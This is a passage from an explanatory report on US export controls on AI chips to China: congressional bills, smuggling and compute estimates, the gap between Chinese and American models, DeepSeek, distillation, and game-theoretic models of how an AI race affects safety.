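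Some opponents worry more about the Chinese military. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security doubt that anyone can verify the exporters' promises about end users, because a buyer can pass chips on once they are in China. Tencent, a likely customer, is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. McGuire concludes that no policy allowing sales can be enforceable and also protect national security, so he would ban all sales. A supporter of sales could answer that the H200 adds little to what the Chinese military can already get, but would then need an estimate of how much compute the military has and how it uses that compute.

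Because Nvidia has sold so few H200s in China, neither side can point to results.

### The Nvidia affair

In the autumn of 2026, the argument about chip sales became a scandal about Nvidia when it emerged that Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had been in a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips to China. American officials allege that Alice Huang is a Chinese spy, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang resigned in November and returned as chief executive within the month. While he was out, Trump called him twice, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

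House investigators questioned Jensen Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information. ABC News reports that lawmakers said Nvidia's general counsel had given a different account from Huang's. According to EconoTimes, nobody had established as of 2 December that any diversion took place.

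Nvidia has appointed a chief compliance officer and set up a board committee on export controls. It also announced on 30 November that it would bring non-US cloud companies that specialise in AI chips into a tracking scheme called Fleet Intelligence, which will cover more than 100,000 chips already in use. Nvidia ships many times that number in a quarter. Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone.

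The affair has also exposed a split between the Commerce and Treasury departments. Commerce promotes American exports and, through BIS, polices them. Lutnick defended the H200 rule before Congress in February and said that Nvidia "must live with" its conditions. Bessent has since faulted Commerce over Megaspeed, and the Treasury helped direct the November rule on remote access. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. The Treasury is not simply the stricter department, though, because Bessent also leads talks with China, and American negotiators have already traded away chip restrictions in such talks.

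### The bills in Congress

Congress first tried to limit the sales in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. It passed the Senate, but Nvidia and the White House lobbied successfully to keep it out of the final defence bill. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, says the H200 rule adopted its main principles (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)).

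After the H200 decision, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act to give Congress the kind of oversight it has over arms sales, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. Sacks endorsed a social media post that called the bill an attack on the president's authority. Khawam finds the constitutional objection weak, because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce and presidents control most exports only under laws Congress has passed.

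Banks introduced a Senate version in April with Elizabeth Warren, a leading Democrat, and four other senators. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would require BIS to refuse all licences for chips more powerful than the H200 class. It would also bar licences for any data-centre chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and exceeds the older, lower limits. This would prevent Nvidia from designing another chip for China just below the new limit. BIS would have to send Congress any application for the H200 or a weaker chip 30 days before approving it, and certify that the buyer did not support the Chinese military. The H20 would need this notice too, because the bill's limits apply to memory speed as well as processing power.

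The bill would also cancel existing licences and block new ones until the administration gives Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The strategy would have to assess whether China would reduce its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips, the question on which Huang and Amodei disagree.

Congress could use the 30 days to pass a resolution against a sale, but the president could veto it. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales under a similar law, and none has stopped a sale. The notice would still give journalists and lawmakers a chance to object before the chips left. In arms sales, committee leaders have often settled their objections with the State Department before the formal notice arrived.

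The version that Banks put into the annual defence bill is milder. It bans the most advanced chips for 18 months instead of indefinitely, and Banks presents it as support for Trump's own policy. Two other bills joined it in the negotiations. As Faisal describes them in early December, the three would do the following:

- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips in data centres abroad.
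- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the methods it contemplated included regular check-ins between a chip and a server. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. This could show that a chip registered in Malaysia was near its registered address,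 but not who was using it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) approved its version of the defence bill on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache* reports that White House officials gave congressional staff their views on the chip measures in late October. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the measures the last approval they needed. He had not backed them before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same morning, Scott opened his committee's hearing with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and said of advanced chips going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

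By 6 December Congress had neither published the final text of the defence bill nor voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures had a good chance of becoming law if they stayed in it. If Trump signed the bill at the end of the year, the Blackwell ban would last until at least the middle of 2028, and he could not offer those chips to Beijing before then.

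The MATCH Act would test relations with allies most. The Dutch company ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators have already replaced a proposed ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission, but this would still give Washington a say over the company's repairs to its own machines.

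## Has the strategy worked?

Congress is fighting over chips that China mostly does not have yet, but the older parts of the strategy have three or four years of results, which are uneven. The United States has gained about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, but its best models are only some months ahead. Sales of chipmaking tools to China rose after US allies restricted them.

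### Who has the compute

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The research group worked from customs records and included the chips China makes itself.

That is about twice Epoch's other estimate, which excludes smuggled chips and puts Chinese companies' share at 5% at the end of 2025. Smuggling probably explains most of the difference. The figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had made or legally imported the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s by then, out of about 22 million worldwide. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is another 660,000, which would bring China's share to 8 or 9%.

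An earlier count by Epoch AI put China's share at 15% in May 2025. It covered known clusters of chips rather than all chips, so the two figures do not show that China's share has fallen. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such cluster data for China as a lower bound because it includes only verified systems and China discloses little.

The difference is also visible at individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

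### What Huawei can make

The controls on tools and memory were supposed to stop China from making up the shortage with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The Ascend 950 does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. At the end of Epoch's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, the figure is 6%.

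Processors were once the main shortage. In 2024 and 2025, Huawei relied largely on dies that TSMC had made for it in breach of the controls. SMIC has since expanded. SemiAnalysis forecast that it would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and thought Huawei needed at most 20,000 of them. But SMIC is still slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC.

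The main shortage is now high-bandwidth memory. Epoch divides Huawei's 2026 output by the memory in each chip:

- 750,000 chips use a cheaper and slower kind of memory. They can read a long prompt well enough but are poor at writing the answer.
- 430,000 use South Korean HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in during 2025.
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

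Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls took effect, and Epoch expects that supply to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China makes would raise that figure to 11%.

These are forecasts, and outsiders have badly underestimated Huawei's output before. The estimate McGuire cited was that Huawei would finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025, but Epoch now puts the year's production at 800,000. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a plan for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for 800,000 two-die chips, or about half of what Epoch now expects. Even an error of that size would leave Huawei with a small fraction of Nvidia's output.

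### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch estimated smuggling in two ways. The first started with the chips alleged in indictments and news reports to have gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers, nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents in total. Epoch reduced this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China. It then scaled the result up, assuming that outsiders had detected about a quarter of the trade, a rate based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100 equivalents.

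For the other calculation, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 would have been smuggled.

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the reported diversions. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. The other case involves Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. If the chips missing from its data centres never went to China, the reported total would fall by more than a third.

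Earlier estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk fall within Epoch's range, but ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of the CNAS method for its dealer count. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the three estimates were independent. As a separate check, trade statistics show that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

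*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) concludes that smuggling significantly undermines the controls. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute supports that conclusion for China's own supply, since it would be a third of the country's compute. But it is only 3% of the world's compute, so the American lead would be large even if every smuggled chip had arrived.

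Rented compute is harder to count, because customs records show where a chip was shipped but not who uses it remotely. None of the smuggling estimates includes it. In one case, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre, equivalent to more than 5,000 H100s. Such deals were generally legal until the November 2026 rule.

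### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well as an American model from the previous December.

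| Chinese model | Tests | Comparable American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own choice | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, cyber only | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |

The measured gap between the two models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI has kept PortBench private, so developers cannot tune their models to it. DeepSeek did not report results on the tests where V4 did worst, while CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results.

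Percentages can make the same gap look negligible. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives around 3%, the lowest on record. When two models both score near the top of a test, a few points can hide a large difference in ability. CAISI avoids this with a statistical method from school exams that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4, so its odds were about 14 times as good. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

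Measuring the gap in months also has problems. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare the Chinese model with the next stronger American model, the next weaker one, or a smooth line through all the American models, and each method gives a different gap. These comparisons also cover only models that companies have let outsiders test, so they leave out any that developers in either country keep private.

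In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which DW described as a rival to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. It did less well in hacking tests run by the British and American governments. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was asked to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on 20 flaws on average. But it completed a simulated attack on a small company's network in one of ten attempts.

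Many customers won't pay more for a model that is half a year ahead. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already widely use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. It also found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that was competitive on price and performance. This is a poor result for a strategy meant to get the world to build on American technology. Chip controls can do little to stop finished models from spreading, because they are distributed as files.

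### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the case that both sides of the controls debate cite most. In December 2024, the company reported that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, which works out at just under two months. It priced an hour at $2:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.6 million

DeepSeek's figure is an estimate of what the final training run would have cost on rented chips. DeepSeek stated that it left out earlier research and experiments, and the figure also excludes staff and chip purchases. American developers were spending tens of millions of dollars or more on comparable runs.

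In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which it made by training V3 on problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct attempts. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which was only months old. A later version of the R1 paper, published in *Nature*, reported that the extra training cost $294,000 on 512 H800s. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company until then, because investors feared that AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought.

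Critics concluded that the controls had failed, because the United States had tried to deny China the means to build such a model and DeepSeek, with about 200 researchers, had built one anyway. They also argued that scarcity had made DeepSeek's engineers better. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek wrote custom code to keep the chips busy despite the H800's slowed connections. It set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks to manage data traffic between chips.

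But the H800 was legal when Nvidia sold it, so V3 is good evidence against the October 2022 rule but offers little evidence about the stricter rule a year later. The $5.6 million is also less surprising than it looked. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling several-fold each year, and that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older.

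DeepSeek's statements suggest that compute still held it back. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In a December 2025 paper on V3.2, the company attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to having less training compute than the leading closed models, and said it planned to use more. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek also tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia chips.

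DeepSeek said that it had optimised V4 for Ascend chips, and according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Reuters later reported that the company had made some use of them. How much of the training was done on those chips is in doubt. Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, which, if true, would be stronger evidence of independence. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that earlier DeepSeek models lagged American ones on both cost and performance. V4, however, was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

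DeepSeek was still about eight months behind the frontier. Its ingenuity has kept it close but has not put it ahead, roughly as one would expect if efficiency can offset a shortage of compute for a time. Because DeepSeek publishes its methods, American companies can apply them too, on many more chips.

### Distillation

Some American officials offer another explanation for how Chinese developers keep up, which is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers everywhere do this, often with their own models, and it is not illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

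Distillation appeals to Chinese companies short of chips because an expensive American model has to solve a hard problem only once, and they can then reuse the answer indefinitely. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 in a similar way. The Shanghai team warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

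Washington objects to the scale and the methods. In an April 2026 memo that ASIS International quotes, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract what American models can do. On 8 September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and accused them of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*

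At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had already called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the accusation extends an old American story about Chinese theft and is likely to lead to controls and sanctions on models and algorithms.

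Sources disagree on how much of the narrowing gap distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, and the House Homeland Security Committee likewise finds that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. Two people who know the Chinese developers' operations called distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents Reuters collected show that the practice is common, but not how much it contributed to any model's ability.

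Distillation has limits as an explanation. It cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and a company still needs chips to train a model on the answers. DeepSeek's savings in V3 came largely from its design, which the company described in enough detail for others to copy. But heavy distillation would fit the test results, in which Chinese models trail by months and never lead, because a follower that learns from the leader has nothing left to copy once it catches up. If American companies blocked the practice and the gap then widened to a year or more, the official would have been right.

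### Factories in the United States

By January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded more than $33 billion in CHIPS Act grants to bring advanced chipmaking back to the United States.

TSMC's first factory in Arizona began volume production at 4 nm at the end of 2024 and made its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025. That month Intel announced that its new Arizona factory was fully operational with its most advanced process. But Samsung has delayed the opening of its Texas factory from 2024 to 2026, and Intel has delayed its Ohio site from 2025 to 2030 or later. Micron expects the first output from its new memory factory in Idaho in 2027.

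Chips made in the United States cost more, though by less than many people feared. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona factory would cost her company 5% to 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan.

TSMC's Arizona output is small. The company planned for its first two factories there to produce a total of 600,000 wafers a year, compared with about 17 million across the whole company. It also keeps its newest process in Taiwan, where it began producing 2 nm chips in late 2025. Blackwell wafers made in Arizona have had to go to Taiwan for packaging because the United States lacked a plant that could package them at scale. The packaging company Amkor is building one nearby and expects to start production in 2028. Until then, a blockade of Taiwan would stop the supply of even the AI chips made in Arizona.

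The grants have helped get leading companies to build chip factories, but the United States still depends on Taiwan for nearly all of its best chips. It is hard to say how much of the building the grants caused, because the companies also received a tax credit of 25% (35% since the start of 2026) and faced the threat of tariffs. Most of the money for AI itself has come from investors. Caixin Global reports that Stanford's index puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion.

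### Chipmaking tools before and after 2023

The alliances produced both the strategy's clearest success and its clearest failure. The success is that no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine has reached China, which Epoch expects to hold SMIC to about half of TSMC's transistor density through 2030.

Sales of other machines to China boomed after the allied restrictions of 2023. ASML's sales to China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, or from 14% of its revenue to 36%. According to SEMI, the industry's trade association, spending in China on chipmaking equipment from all suppliers rose from $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024. In October 2025, the House Select Committee on China found that the five largest toolmakers, three of them American, had sold China about $38 billion of equipment in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2022.

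There were several reasons. The Dutch restrictions began in September 2023, but ASML could keep shipping under existing licences until the end of the year, and Chinese factories hurried to take delivery. ASML also had a backlog of Chinese orders to fill as customers elsewhere postponed theirs. Most of the tools were for older chips, which the rules deliberately did not restrict. But a factory can use some of the same machines to make 7 nm chips, and SMIC's capacity to make advanced chips grew in these years.

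The surge has since subsided, and ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The controls may finally be reducing demand, or Chinese factories may have bought enough for now. The machines they bought will run for many years if someone services them, which is why Congress has been arguing about repairs.

### What would have happened without the controls

None of these figures shows what China would have done with free access to chips, which might have given it far more compute. In his analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese companies had the money and were eager to buy even the weakened H20. By Epoch's count, they imported almost $18 billion worth of it between its launch in 2024 and the ban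 in April 2025.

The link between compute and model performance is weaker. Frontier training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, so a model seven months behind would, all else equal, have been trained with about 2.3 times less compute. But the United States has gained about seven times as much compute as China. Developers use only part of their chips for any single training run, and Chinese companies may make up some of the difference by putting a larger share of theirs into one run or renting more abroad. They may also get more from each chip, or need less compute because they train on American models' answers.

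The timing of the controls makes their effect harder to see. Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800 until late 2023, then the H20 until 2025, and they had more than two years after the first controls on AI chips to stockpile foreign memory. Each new limit came with a warning or a grace period. As a result, Chinese models in 2025 and 2026 ran partly on hardware that a faster and tighter policy would have blocked. If Epoch is right that the memory stockpile runs out in 2026, the controls should have a stronger effect from 2027. If Chinese models still trailed American ones by six or eight months at that point, that would be hard to reconcile with the claim that compute decides the race.

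The controls are also only partly responsible for China's push for self-sufficiency. Beijing had set its targets for domestic chips in 2015, and it would have gone on subsidising SMIC and Huawei without American pressure. But the controls gave Chinese AI developers a reason to give up Nvidia, whose better chips and software they had kept using despite the subsidies.

### Lost sales and Chinese substitutes

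Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips fell from 95% to zero. Nvidia has coped easily with the loss so far. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in the quarter to July 2025, but its data-centre computing revenue fell by only 1% from the previous quarter and was 50% higher than a year earlier. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) reports that Nvidia has now halted its H200 shipments and forecasts no data-centre computing revenue from China for the quarter to January 2027.

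American toolmakers have mostly avoided the losses they expected from the tool controls, largely because the controls stopped so little of the trade. Lam Research warned in October 2022 that the new rules would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales the next year, yet China's share of its revenue rose from 26% to 42% in the year to June 2024. Stricter controls, such as those in the MATCH Act, would cost these companies more.

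The strategy's lasting drawback could be that Chinese chips replace American ones. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least as measured by the chips' rated speed. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year. In August 2025, one of its executives was already claiming that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American limits. Huawei's production figures do not support that claim, but its software may improve faster than its factories. Nvidia's programming tools became so good partly because the best AI developers used them, complained about problems and helped fix them. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips now do the same for Huawei's tools.

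China's switch to domestic chips is furthest along in running finished models. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the Global Times that Chinese chips could already handle much of that work, and that existing Nvidia H20s and H200s could sustain current operations for another six to twelve months. Training the next generation of models will be harder, he said, because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months. Companies that have rewritten their software for Huawei's Ascend chips have little reason to rewrite it again, so Nvidia might not regain those sales even if Washington lifted the controls.

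## Does a race make AI more dangerous?

The United States has sought the largest possible lead over China, and its AI models are now some months ahead. But competition may make AI more dangerous if developers skip precautions to win. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem with simple mathematical models. These models can't estimate the real chance of a disaster, but they show what the risk depends on and why people who agree about the danger still disagree about the remedy.

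### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, and several later models build on it. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins. The probability that its AI works as intended equals the team's safety level. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

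A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know each other's capability, and one leads by Δ. The leader would like to be careful, but if it is too careful the other team can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. To do that, the laggard has to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, the laggard has two options:

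- overtaking, which is worth at most s − Δ
- staying behind, which is worth s × (1 − e)

For the rival, staying behind is at least as good as overtaking whenever the leader's safety level, s, is no more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1, without giving the rival a reason to overtake. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that level.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
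|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, the laggard could overtake with a safety level just under 0.3, which would give it a just under 30% chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds half the time, and the laggard values that success 60% as much as its own, for an expected value of 0.3. The laggard therefore gains nothing by lowering its safety level to overtake.

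Both sides of the American policy dispute can find support in these numbers. Supporters of export controls want a bigger lead and supporters of diplomacy want less enmity, and either change makes a disaster less likely. Each change also increases the benefit of the other. An extra 0.1 of lead adds 0.1 to the leader's safety when enmity is 1, but 0.25 when enmity is 0.4. However, a policy could raise both the lead and enmity. If a new chip control doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5.

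With more than two teams, Δ is the leader's advantage over the second-placed team, which in AI is usually another American company. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Chip controls on China do not widen that gap. Adding competitors also raises the risk in this version of the model. At full enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. Amodei's answer, in a ChinaTalk interview soon after DeepSeek published R1, was that a single law can bind all the American companies, while no authority stands above the United States and China.

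The model is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that precautions only slow developers down, when they can also prevent accidents that cause delays. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a study for the research group Forethought, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If better precautions would have prevented some of that delay, they would have made up for part of the time they took.

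### Knowing how close the rival is

It seems natural that rivals who know more about each other should be safer, since fear of the unknown drives many arms races. Armstrong and colleagues found that this need not be so. Each team's capability in their model lies somewhere between 0 and μ, and when μ is high, skill counts for more and cutting corners for less. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

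| Enmity (e) | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, but this is unrealistic because a laboratory knows roughly what it can do. When capabilities are secret, a weak team cuts corners because it suspects it is behind, but it wins only if the other team is also weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will both cut corners if they learn they are close. Openness helps when the teams learn they are far apart and the one behind gives up.

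*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the earlier model, in which the team with the higher score always wins. A higher score now only makes winning more likely, by an amount that depends on what the paper calls decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time, and at 30 it wins about 95% of the time. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a team can greatly improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and riskier when it is above that.

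Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases to illustrate how much beliefs matter. Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The model suggests that the Americans might have given up if they had known for certain that they were hopelessly behind. But they had only the boast and their own alarming estimates, so they built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose such cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

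AI looks more like the public case. Companies publish test scores, outsiders can download the best Chinese models, and both governments know that the gap is months rather than years. Whether that knowledge is dangerous depends on how decisive a lead is. So far small leads have not decided much. DeepSeek, for example, quickly released a rival to OpenAI's o1. This could change if AI systems take over building better AI systems, because a lead of a few months might then grow instead of shrinking. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this process had drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, leads are becoming more decisive between rivals who already know they are close, which is the most dangerous combination in the model.

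### What the laggard does

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a bigger lead never increases the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that it sometimes can. In its model, states gain knowledge over time and can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits unless it catches up, so a clear lead is safer. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a technology it doesn't yet understand, and the shared risk falls when it catches up.

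China's developers are capable and not far behind, and relations are poor, so the second case may describe them better. On this model, an American lead of seven months could be worse than either a tie or a lead of many years. Supporters of tighter controls can reply that the US should therefore make its lead much bigger, which is consistent with the model. But the lead would have to pass through the dangerous range as it grew, and the lead in AI systems has hardly grown since 2023.

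People playing a simplified AI race behave somewhat as the theory predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. The study concludes that both competition and each person's taste for risk drove these choices. Governments and companies have more to lose than players in a game, and more people who can object to their decisions, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

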